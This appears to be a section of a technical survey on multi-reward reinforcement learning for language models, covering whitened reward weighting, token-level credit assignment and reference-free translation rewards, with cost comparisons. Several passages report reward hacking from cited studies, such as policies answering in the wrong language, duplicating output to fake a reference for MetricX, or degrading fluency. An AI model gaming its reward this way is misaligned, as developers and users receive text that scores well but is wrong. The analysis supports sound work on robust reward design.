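Equal spreads don't guarantee equal influence, because sub-rewards can be correlated. Suppose preference, faithfulness and fluency each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. Preference and fluency have a correlation of 0.8, since judges dislike bad language, and neither is correlated with faithfulness. The variance of the sum is

$$\text{Var} = 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4.6.$$

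Preference and fluency together account for 3.6 of the variance in the total reward, or 78%, compared with 67% if all three sub-rewards were uncorrelated. The correlation between preference and fluency also lowers faithfulness's correlation with the total from 0.58 to 0.47.

Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights are for. A developer who values fluency for its own sake, in addition to preference, may be happy to count the shared part twice. But if the developer added fluency only to catch what the preference model misses, it now has more influence than intended.

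Their method, WAS-PO (November 2026), removes the overlap by *whitening*. It converts the normalised sub-rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the originals, and applies the chosen weights to these components. In the example, this amounts to multiplying preference and fluency by $1/\sqrt{1.8}$, or about 0.75, which brings their share back to 67%. A developer could get the same result by setting those weights by hand.

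Unequal weights make whitening risky. If preference has a weight of 1 and fluency 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the weight on the original fluency score to exactly zero. Any stronger correlation makes it negative, so the policy gains reward by writing less fluently. For weights $a > b > 0$, the lighter sub-reward turns negative when the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

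This happened in a test on school mathematics, where the format reward counted only if the answer was correct. The two rewards therefore had a correlation of about 0.98 at first. Accuracy had a weight of 1 and format 0.3, which puts the threshold at 0.55. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

The main experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling. Training reward is the weighted total averaged over the run, so it can't be compared between rows. Accuracy was measured on prompts the model hadn't trained on.

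| Number of rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO trailed GDPO in training reward with two rewards and led with three or four, but it never had the best accuracy, so Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend it for improving accuracy. They can't attribute the higher training reward to whitening, because WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each group, and they didn't test the two changes separately with three or four rewards. One possible explanation they give is that GDPO magnified tiny differences in length, the same problem as with the fluency scores above.

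In the table, plain GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO with two and four rewards, which also weakens the case for GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues ran no tests with learned reward models. For prose, their advice to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened is more useful than whitening.

### Sending each reward to the words it concerns

All these methods give every token in an output the same advantage. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use a method called MRTPO to divide each sub-reward's advantage between the tokens:

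1. The program collects the information that each checker uses, such as the required format or a reference answer.
2. The policy rereads its own output with all of this information in the prompt, and again without the information for one checker.
3. At each token, the program measures how much the policy's predictions differ between the two readings. A large difference means that the token is relevant to that checker.
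4. The program gives relevant tokens more of that sub-reward's advantage and the others less.

The weight of token $t$ for sub-reward $k$ is

$$w_{k,t} = (1 - \beta) + \beta \, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k},$$

where $q_{k,t}$ is the difference at that token, $\bar{q}_k$ its average over the output, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A token four times as relevant as average gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant one gets half.

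A similar method for faithfulness could compare the policy's predictions with and without the newspaper sentence. For the false summary in the council example, "The council did approve the plan", the predictions would probably differ most at "approve", where the source makes "not" more likely, so most of the penalty would fall there.

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on writing database queries, following instructions and calling tools.

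| Task and model | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen3 4B | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 57.4% |

Shuffling the token weights within each output lowered the 7B model's score on database queries to 71.0%, so the gain depends on assigning the advantage to the right tokens. In tool calling, the final scores were close to GDPO's, but learning was much faster. After ten steps, the smaller model used the required format 97% of the time, compared with 2% under GDPO. Each training step took 10 to 20% longer.

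Training again used rewards that a program can check, and models with at most 7 billion parameters. Rewards from a language-model judge remain untested. An overall preference score would be especially difficult, because the judge's reasons aren't available as text that the program can add or remove.

### Fading a sub-reward out

The balance between sub-rewards can also change on a schedule. Motwani and colleagues add criteria one at a time, whereas Jeong and colleagues remove them. Jeong and colleagues' system, MaxIM (November 2026), trains a summariser to keep running notes for another model. The main reward depends on how useful the notes are for the task. In the test on scientific papers, the summariser reads a paper in pieces and keeps at most 500 tokens of notes, which a frozen model uses to answer multiple-choice questions.

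This reward comes only at the end of a paper, so it gives little information about which earlier updates helped or hurt. The coverage and faithfulness scores provide that feedback because they are computed after every update. They have full weight early in training and then fade to zero, leaving only the task reward. The table shows how the timing of this fade affected the score on the questions, where a wrong answer loses a third of a point and declining to answer loses nothing.

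| When the extra rewards fade | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra rewards at all | 54.4% |
| Never | 57.1% |
| Between 13% and 60% of training | 61.2% |
| Between 45% and 60% | 66.4% |
| Between 65% and 90% | 61.1% |

The extra rewards added only 2.7 points when they stayed on throughout, but 12 points with the best schedule. Jeong and colleagues explain that the scores first guide the policy towards informative notes, and that removing them lets training focus on the task without the policy learning the scorer's errors. The best timing is less certain than the table suggests. On 44 validation papers, the four versions with extra rewards ranged only from 73.2% to 75.9%, and the reported margins of error cover differences between papers, not between training runs.

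Besides the runs with and without faithfulness described earlier, Jeong and colleagues trained one version on the task reward alone and one without the task reward. The second test in the table used notes about chatbot users. A model judge rated the users' satisfaction from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much the rating changed compared with a chatbot without notes.

| Rewards used in training | Score on papers | Change in user satisfaction | Contradicted claims about users |
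|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 54.4% | −0.30 | 7.0% |
| Task and coverage | 51.5% | −0.18 | 6.5% |
| Coverage and faithfulness | 50.3% | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| All three | 66.4% | +0.05 | 4.3% |

On the papers, adding coverage without faithfulness made the notes worse, so a developer can't judge a sub-reward by testing it alone. User satisfaction improved only very slightly over having no notes, though notes from the model trained on the task reward alone were worse than none.

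MaxIM comes closer to open-ended prose than the experiments on mathematics or tool calling, but its test on papers still relies on questions with known answers, which provide a task reward that can guide training as the other rewards fade. A summariser that writes for human readers may have no such reward. If its faithfulness reward were faded out, nothing would stop the policy from adding false statements that readers like.

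## Whether a reference-free score can stand for quality

Every way of combining sub-rewards assumes that a text with a higher score is usually a better text. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that this assumption is unsafe for reference-free scores, because such scores favour the kind of text the scoring model itself would produce. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these scores to measure progress in translation or summarisation.

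### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A reference-free score $M(x, y)$ depends only on the input and the output.
2. Any such score defines a generator $g(x) = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$, which picks the highest-scoring output for each input. Finding that output may take far too long in practice, but it exists.
3. No system can beat this generator on the score, so a developer who keeps raising a system's score moves its outputs towards the generator's.
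4. The generator makes mistakes. Where a good human text differs from the generator's output, the score counts the difference against the human text, so optimising the score leads away from human quality.

The problem is clearest with Prism-src, which scores a translation by the average log-probability that a translation model gives it. Deutsch and colleagues could therefore run the same model to look for translations that score well. One German sentence, "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", is about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover. "Kater" can also mean a cat. The human translation ended "he only has quite a hangover" and scored −1.6. The model's own translation ended "he has only one powerful cat" and got a better score, −0.4.

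Other scores can't write text, but a developer can still search for outputs that score highly on them. COMET-QE is a network trained to predict human ratings from the source and the translation. Deutsch and colleagues had a strong system produce several translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score, a procedure called reranking. On German-to-English, the translations they kept scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. But when they compared the outputs of such searches with references, the quality was often average or worse.

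To test the third step, Deutsch and colleagues used the generator's outputs as references and measured how closely other systems' translations resembled them. On average, this resemblance correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src and 0.92 with COMET-QE. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because good translations resemble one another, and any two measures that partly track quality will correlate. They acknowledge that an earlier study found no sign that Prism-src's preference for similar outputs had distorted its ranking of systems.

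### What the premises establish

The first premise applies to more than translation scores. Preference models and most of the faithfulness and fluency scores in the earlier sections also read only the request and the response. Deutsch and colleagues accept that a reference has no obvious use in judging fluency or faithfulness. But they recommend using reference-free scores only for diagnosis, because a fluency score computed with a language model favours that model's own summaries over all others.

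The second premise is true but proves little, because a perfect judge would also define a generator, one that writes perfect text. A reference-based reward has a highest-scoring output too, since each training input comes with a fixed reference. For BLEU, that output is the reference itself, which is usually a decent text. The important question is whether a score's highest-scoring outputs are good or are the ones the scorer overrates most.

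Searching for high scores selects for overestimates as well as for quality, but it doesn't have to make the text worse. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any expected gain in the score is then a gain in quality, however many candidates the developer searches. Quality falls only if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring texts, as they are when the scorer overrates some kind of bad text that a policy can learn to produce.

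### Human judgements of reranked translations

Deutsch and colleagues relied on reference-based metrics to evaluate the reranked outputs, and list this as a limitation. They didn't use human ratings because a fair comparison would have meant rating the other systems again too. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) did have annotators rate translations from 1 to 5, including some that COMET-QE had picked from up to 200 candidates. The last row of the table comes from a weighted sum of four reference-free scores and the translation model's own log-probability.

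| Translation | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary decoding | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Picked by COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Picked by the weighted sum | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |

Human raters scored COMET-QE's picks below ordinary decoding on all four datasets, though by only 0.01 on one. In a closer check of the English–Russian translations, annotators marked 80 critical errors in COMET-QE's picks and 49 in the ordinary translations. These human judgments confirmed the conclusion that Deutsch and colleagues had reached without any. Scoring against references wouldn't necessarily have revealed the damage, because COMET, the version that uses a reference, also scored COMET-QE's picks above ordinary decoding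 on all four datasets.

At least one reference-free score avoided this failure. A year later, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, used a newer score, MetricX-XXL-QE, to choose among 256 English-to-German candidates. Professional translators marked the errors, counting 5 points for a major one and 1 for most minor ones. The average error score fell from 1.422 for ordinary decoding to 1.289 for the chosen translations. The two studies used different translation models and texts, so the scorer may not explain the whole difference in their results.

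### Training with limited optimisation

Deutsch and colleagues wrote about evaluation, where researchers compete to raise a score as far as they can, but a developer who trains on a score can stop earlier and check the result by other means. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues took a model already trained on human references, had it translate new text, and trained it on the translations that MetricX-XXL-QE rated highest. The model's error score fell from 1.183 to 1.099. One round of selection from the model's own outputs exploited the score only slightly.

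In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty sets the limit. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that gets the highest expected reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the frozen copy. Suppose the frozen copy writes "hangover" five times as often as "cat", and the reward is Prism-src, which favours "cat" by 1.2 points. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the relative probability of "cat" by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3, and "hangover" remains the likelier translation. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 11, and "cat" becomes about twice as likely as "hangover". A strong penalty therefore keeps most of the policy's knowledge intact, but any training on this reward makes the mistake more common.

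When the score ranks a sentence's translations correctly, the same formula makes the good ones more common. At first these gains can outweigh the losses. This is consistent with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which found that summaries improved before over-optimisation made them worse.

A short run can still do harm if the scorer rewards the wrong kind of text. In *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrero Castelló (2026) trained a model to translate into Valencian, a western variety of Catalan. She measured dialect by how often the model used the Valencian form from 35 pairs of words, such as "hui" over the eastern "avui" for "today". Supervised training raised the share from 3.2% to 41.0%. She then ran GRPO with two rewards, ChrF against Valencian references and a reference-free classifier,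 trained on Eastern Catalan, that estimated whether a person had written the text. After 80 steps, with a weight of at most 0.3 on the classifier, the share of Valencian forms had dropped to 15.9%.

Deutsch and colleagues predict this drift, which happened even though a reference-based reward had most of the weight. A second version replaced the classifier with a measure of varied vocabulary, a penalty for copying the Spanish, and COMET. This version kept the share at 36.2%, but it also trained on twice as many sentences, so the comparison isn't exact.

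### Joining scores with different errors

A sum of reference-free scores is still reference-free, and so is a product or a sum with vetoes. The argument therefore also applies to the combined reward, which has its own highest-scoring output. Combining scores only changes which output that is, but the new one can be better, because exploiting a flaw in one scorer no longer helps if it loses more on the others than it gains.

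How much this helps depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. If $k$ scores have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $c$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (k - 1)\,c)}{k}.$$

Averaging four scores halves the typical error if their errors are uncorrelated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 21%, and adding more scores can never bring it above 29%.

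Translation scores share some errors. Zaranis, Attanasio and Agrawal (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, found that when the source doesn't reveal a person's gender, leading reference-free scores rate masculine translations above feminine ones and penalize neutral ones. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports a systematic length bias. Adding up several scores that share a bias does not remove it, and a policy can learn the bias from all of them at once.

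The weighted sum in the table above is the best evidence that combining scores can work. Annotators preferred the translations it selected to those from ordinary decoding on all four datasets, and the gains were statistically significant on the two with small models. On English–French, they rated its selections slightly above the human reference. Although the sum scores translations without references, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues used references to set its weights, choosing those that gave the highest COMET score on validation texts. The sum also included the translation model's log-probability, which discourages unusual outputs much as a KL penalty does.

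### Quality estimation as a reward

Translation is a good place to test a composed reward because researchers there have worked for years on reference-free scoring, which they call quality estimation. It was originally meant to flag translations that needed correction by a person or contained a dangerous error. Some estimators, such as COMET-QE, CometKiwi and MetricX, predict a rating for the whole translation. Others mark the faulty words and the severity of each error, and a program adds up the penalties.

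Quality estimation is most attractive for languages with few human translations to learn from. In March 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used it to train language models that translate among 101 languages, starting from text in one language at a time. Their first reward was MetricX-24 alone, which gives each translation a score between −25 and 0. Training exploited it in several ways:

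- **Wrong language.** The score doesn't depend on which language the user asked for. After training, 92.43% of the translations by one model, LLaMAX, were in the wrong language, compared with 7.67% before.
- **No translation.** Some outputs rephrased the source in its own language. For a sentence about the founder of the company Ring, which the model should have put into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −0.66.
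- **Additions and omissions.** A Chinese version of the same sentence scored −3.70 although it had invented a shop that attracted customers with doorbells.
- **A fake reference.** MetricX-24 can also read a reference placed after the translation. A very small model learned to write its translation twice, so that the second copy took the reference's place. It did this every time, but larger models never did.

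Liu, Ouyang and colleagues added two checks and called the resulting method WALAR. The first sets the reward to −25, whatever the other scores, if a language-identification program doesn't detect the requested language in the translation. The second, word alignment, compares an embedding of each source word with an embedding of each word in the translation and pairs the words that match in both directions. The alignment score is the F1 of these pairs, calculated as for ROUGE but with the source in place of the reference.

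Invented material lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. Copying a source word would score as an excellent match, so another program first masks any words in the wrong language. For a translation in the right language, the reward is the MetricX-24 score plus 20 times the alignment score.

The table shows what each part contributed for LLaMAX. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. xCOMET is a learned metric that here also uses the reference, and outputs in the wrong language get its minimum score. Both columns cover translations from a group of representative languages.

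| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Both checks (WALAR) | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With only the language check, the translations were much longer than the human references, which averaged 62.0 tokens, and matched them less well than before training. Yet they got the best xCOMET score, so someone who tested the model with xCOMET alone would have left out the word alignment.

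Across all 1,414 language pairs, WALAR raised LLaMAX's spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49 and its average rating by Gemini 3 Flash from 57 to 67 out of 100. spBLEU rose less for two other models, by 0.50 and 0.96 points. A dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters still had a higher spBLEU than any of them, at 24.32. Native speakers compared LLaMAX's translations before and after training for two language pairs. They preferred the new version 42% of the time and the old one 24% for Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and the new version 51% of the time and the old one 10% for English to Kannada.

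Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also used references to help design their reward. They tried six weights for word alignment. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but made the MetricX score worse. They trusted spBLEU because the reward didn't include it. At a weight of 25, spBLEU fell. They also used spBLEU to exclude language pairs that were too easy or too hard, though skipping this step did little harm.

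Word alignment can also score a literal translation of an idiom above a correct one. Deutsch and colleagues give the German idiom "mit Mann und Maus", which means "with all means available". The literal "with man and mouse" matches the German word for word, whereas the human translator's "threw everything they had" would probably leave several words unpaired. WALAR's reward may therefore train a policy to translate idioms literally, though this is a much smaller fault than answering in the wrong language.

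*Translation with Thought* (2026) describes similar exploits, in which vague paraphrases and copied source words raised a semantic-similarity reward. The paper's remedy was to add BLEU, which needs references.

### Thirteen languages without references

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, compared training on a reference-free reward with supervised training on references. They used the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and translated from English into 13 languages. The reward was the average of a CometKiwi score, which estimates quality, and a LaBSE score, which measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning by comparing their embeddings.

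GRPO training used about 1,000 English sentences three times, without any translations. Supervised training used the same sentences with human translations, either once or three times. The table shows the smaller model's results on chrF++, a version of ChrF that also counts word matches.

| Target language | Before training | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, three passes | Reference-free GRPO |
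|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 52.69 | +1.10 | +2.48 | +2.93 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | +1.43 | +2.85 | +3.01 |
| Traditional Chinese | 16.60 | +3.74 | +5.67 | +5.07 |
| Turkish | 56.49 | +0.68 | +1.80 | +0.95 |
| Arabic | 54.72 | +0.41 | +1.27 | +0.10 |
| Average of all 13 | 41.34 | +1.13 | +2.08 | +1.67 |

GRPO improved every language and beat one supervised pass on nine of them, but three supervised passes beat GRPO on ten. GRPO used no references, yet achieved about 80% of the average gain from three supervised passes. These results don't show how the two methods would compare with a larger set of references, from which supervised training might gain much more.

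Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages and noticed only the largest improvement. In Traditional Chinese, they preferred the GRPO version 68% of the time and the original 8%. In Turkish, Bengali and Polish, they had no significant preference. The original model often mixed up Traditional and Simplified characters, so part of the gain in Traditional Chinese may come from fixing that defect.

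The reward showed limits in two languages. One was Arabic, which hardly improved. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this partly to CometKiwi handling Arabic word formation poorly. Their check doesn't support this well, since the combined reward separated good translations from bad ones better in Arabic than in any other language. But they ran that check on translations made for the purpose, which may have differed more clearly than a policy's own outputs do.

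The Tibetan score improved at first but collapsed to below 2 in a longer run of 10,000 steps. The rewards within each group of candidates had become nearly identical, and GRPO magnified the tiny differences between them. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say that developers must test on held-out text and stop training in time.

They chose two scores so that one could catch what the other missed. LaBSE and CometKiwi had a correlation of 0.528 over 5,060 translations. They take this as evidence that the scores complement each other, but a modest correlation could also mean that one of the scores is noisy. The benefit of combining them in a reward depends on how much their errors overlap, and measuring that requires human ratings.

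Both scoring models were also trained on large collections of translated text, so building them required references even though training the policy did not. The reward may be unreliable for a language missing from those collections.

### TranslateGemma

Google has used a larger mixture of rewards in its translation models. In *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025* (2025), Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues found that changing the balance between reference-based and quality-estimation rewards made a model's style more literal or more creative. They chose the creative version as their main competition entry, accepting some risk to accuracy, because they expected people to prefer its more natural text.

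The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (January 2026) describes open models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google's researchers started from Gemma 3, a general language model, trained it on translations with supervised learning, and then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Scores | Uses a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-QE | Predicted error score | Whole translation | No |
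| AutoMQM | Errors, marked by a model trained on translators' annotations | Individual words | No |
| ChrF | Shared runs of characters | Whole translation | Yes, synthetic |
| Naturalness judge | Phrases that don't sound like a native speaker's | Individual words | No |
| General reward model | Reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability | Whole translation | No |

The researchers put the rewards on similar scales by hand. MetricX gives 0 to a perfect translation and 25 to the worst, so they used 5 minus its score. They also doubled the ChrF score.

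Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each text, and MetricX-24-QE helped to select the best as synthetic references. ChrF therefore rewarded similarity to translations chosen with nearly the same scorer that supplied the first reward. These references closely resemble those that Deutsch and colleagues built from a metric's highest-scoring outputs, so any weakness in MetricX could affect both rewards. ChrF could still help by keeping the policy close to one complete translation in the right language. The researchers used some human translations in the supervised stage, but none in reinforcement learning.

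Two of the rewards apply to particular words, and the trainer adds them to the others as follows:

1. It computes an advantage from the rewards for the whole translation and gives it to every token.
2. It computes separate advantages for individual tokens from the errors that AutoMQM and the naturalness judge have marked.
3. It adds the two for each token and normalises the results over the whole batch.

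Suppose a translation is better than average and gets an advantage of +0.5, but one mistranslated word has its own advantage of −1.5. Before normalisation, the two add up to −1.0 for that word, while the other words keep +0.5. The update then makes the wrong word less likely and the others more likely. Plain GRPO would have made every word more likely, including the wrong one.

Models of every size improved on automatic metrics. The table averages scores over translations from English into 55 languages and regional varieties. Lower MetricX scores and higher Comet22 scores are better. Comet22 wasn't one of the rewards.

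| Size | MetricX, Gemma 3 | MetricX, TranslateGemma | Comet22, Gemma 3 | Comet22, TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12B | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

MetricX scores improved for all 55 targets. Professional translators then marked errors in translations of news, literary and social media texts in ten language pairs. Lower scores are better on both measures.

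| Pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
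| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

At 27 billion parameters, seven language pairs improved, and the two with German as the target stayed level. This is good evidence that a mostly reference-free mixture can be part of a recipe that produces better translations. But translators didn't judge the model between the supervised stage and reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

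Japanese-to-English translation got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because of mistranslated names, even though other kinds of error became less common. The automatic test couldn't have revealed this because it covered only translations out of English. The characters in a Japanese name can often be read in several ways, so a scorer that sees only the source may be unable to determine the right English spelling. That may have contributed to the errors, but the report doesn't investigate their cause.

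The smaller model's results give more reason for caution. TranslateGemma 12B scores better on MetricX than the untrained 27B model for all seven English pairs in the table. The translators also preferred the 12B model on Italian and, narrowly, on Marathi, but they rated the two models equal on Swahili and the 12B model worse on German, Korean, Chinese and Serbian. On Serbian, the 12B model's MetricX score was 2.68 and the untrained 27B model's was 3.75, but the translators' error scores were 15.8 and 10.4 (lower is better on both). The automatic and human tests used different texts, which may explain some of the disagreement. But training had rewarded the 12B model for doing well on a version of MetricX, so MetricX was likely to overrate it.

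## What references cost and what they add

A developer who trains on human references pays people to write and check them, and pays again for each new language or subject. When many different answers are good, even a well-written reference may be a poor guide. Training without references replaces these expenses with others, because people must rate outputs, a model must score every sample, and someone must repair the reward when the policy learns to exploit it.

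### Writing and checking references

Translation has the clearest prices because translators often charge by the word. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of Hong Kong court judgments, puts professional translation at $0.12 a word, a minimum rate credited to the American Translators Association. At that rate, one judgment of 11,585 words would cost $1,390. GPT-4o translated it for about $0.39. Adding a human editor at $0.04 a word would bring the total to about a third of the professional price.

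Some texts cost much more. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) estimates that translating this collection into French would have cost €50,000 for 136,656 words, or €0.37 a word, before allowing for technical vocabulary. The researchers corrected machine translations instead.

In *Practical Comparable Data Collection for Low-Resource Languages via Images* (2020), workers in India wrote 2,500 image captions from scratch, averaging 46 words and about four minutes each. They earned $1.17 an hour, so a caption cost 8 cents. At $31.56 an hour, the rate the study gives for professional English–Hindi translators, the same four minutes would cost about $2. A summary of similar length would take longer, because the writer has to read the source first.

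Very cheap references need more checking. *Milimili. Collecting Parallel Data via Crowdsourcing* (2023) reports paying $0.02 per translation and $0.01 for every ten checks. It advises against using the results as test data because their quality falls short of professional work. It also found that workers turned to machine translation when it existed for the language, so a developer who pays for human references can receive synthetic ones.

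Professional translations need checking too. For *SMOL*, Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) commissioned translations from English into 115 languages with little existing data. They looked for duplicates, odd lengths and suspicious similarity to Google Translate output, and used a program to confirm that the translations were in the right language. They couldn't check fluency across the whole dataset, because for some languages they had neither a trusted native speaker outside the translation agency nor a trustworthy language model.

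Their collection also shows how expensive it is to renew references for each language. At $0.12 a word, its 6.1 million translated words would cost about $730,000, though rates for rare languages may differ. Caswell and colleagues point out that a team that has spent its budget can't try again with better source texts. They saved effort by reusing the same English texts for every language, but this caused problems when they trained a model to translate into English. Each English sentence appeared about 115 times per pass, and the model overfitted and got worse in all language pairs.

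In the other direction, training Gemini 2.0 Flash on the references raised ChrF by 3.3 to 3.6 points. Putting ten well-chosen translations in the prompt, without this training, achieved about two thirds of that gain, so a developer with a few good references may not need to train on them.

Ito and colleagues say many tasks need several references, which multiplies the price. At $0.12 a word, five translations of a 100-word passage would cost $60. Chang and colleagues note that a good reference for a complex, open-ended request can cost more than a preference judgement.

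### Ratings, judges and repairs

Choosing between two texts takes less work than writing one. For *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), crowd workers compared summaries at $0.25 a judgement, or $0.75 for a pair judged by three workers. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three people judged a pair for ¥6.3, whereas GPT-3.5 judged all nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human label costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's list price, and a GPT-4 label costs $0.06. Its estimates exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the model.

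Model judgements have since become far cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to compare 110,448 pairs of summaries 32 times each for $2,112, or about $0.0006 per comparison. They assume human preference data costs $1.30 per example, based on crowd workers' pay for a 2022 dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, so this figure is only a rough guide to other tasks.

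Experts who can write criteria are harder to find, but a developer may not have to pay them to do it. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics from references, and those rubrics did at least as well as human-written ones.

Fixing a reward has no set price per item, and it may also require references. For example, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used some to set the weight of their word-alignment check.

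### Where the cheaper option changes

Suppose a developer wants to train a translation policy on $N$ passages of 100 words each. At $0.12 a word, a reference costs $12, and scoring outputs against it with BLEU or ChrF costs almost nothing. The alternative is to buy 10,000 human preference pairs at $1.30 each, train a preference model on them, and score eight outputs per passage. At $0.0006 per score, the scoring comes to $0.0048 per passage. The two options cost the same when

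$$12N = 13{,}000 + 0.0048N,$$

which gives $N \approx 1{,}084$. References are cheaper below that number of passages, and the preference model is cheaper above it.

The table repeats the calculation with other prices. The second row uses as many comparisons as OpenAI's researchers collected for Reddit summaries in 2020. The synthetic pairs cost $0.0194 each, the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for summaries.

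| Reference | Price per passage | Preference data | Price of the data | Preference model is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | $12.00 | 10,000 human pairs | $13,000 | 1,084 passages |
| Professional | $12.00 | 64,832 human pairs | $84,282 | about 7,000 passages |
| Professional | $12.00 | 10,000 synthetic pairs | $194 | 16 passages |
| GPT-4o, edited by a person | $4.00 | 10,000 human pairs | $13,000 | about 3,250 passages |
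| GPT-4o, unedited | $0.0034 | 10,000 human pairs | $13,000 | never |

Scoring adds only about $5 for 1,084 passages, so it hardly affects the result when people write the references. It matters in the last row, where scoring eight outputs costs more than the reference itself.

The main uncertainty is the price and number of preference pairs. Translation judges have to know both languages, so they probably cost more than $1.30 per pair. At twice that price, the first answer doubles to about 2,170 passages. The number of pairs a developer needs also varies, and Böhm and colleagues managed with ratings of 2,500 summaries. The calculation leaves out the computing time to train the preference model and any repairs to the reward, and including them would favour references. But a preference model can score new passages of the same kind without further human work, while every new passage needs its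 own reference.

### Synthetic references

Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, answer 60,000 prompts for about $40, or less than a tenth of a cent per reference, so price is no longer much of an obstacle. But a developer who uses such references also takes on the stronger model's mistakes. If that model summarised the newspaper sentence in the council example as "The council approved the plan", overlap with this reference would favour the false summary, A. A judge told to check facts against the reference would also mark down the true summary, B.

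Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost by using them to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to reproduce the preferred answer in each pair, which therefore served as a reference, and then trained it with DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic prompts and answers, and Qwen3-32B chose between the answers. For $1,000, the researchers could buy 769 human examples or about 51,500 synthetic pairs of summaries.

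On summarisation, synthetic data gave better results than human data at every budget. A judge model preferred the Llama policy's summaries to the test set's references 72% of the time after training on synthetic data, and 59% of the time after training on $13,000 worth of human data. On general requests, human data did better than synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. Splitting that budget between the two kinds of data generally gave worse results than using the better kind alone.

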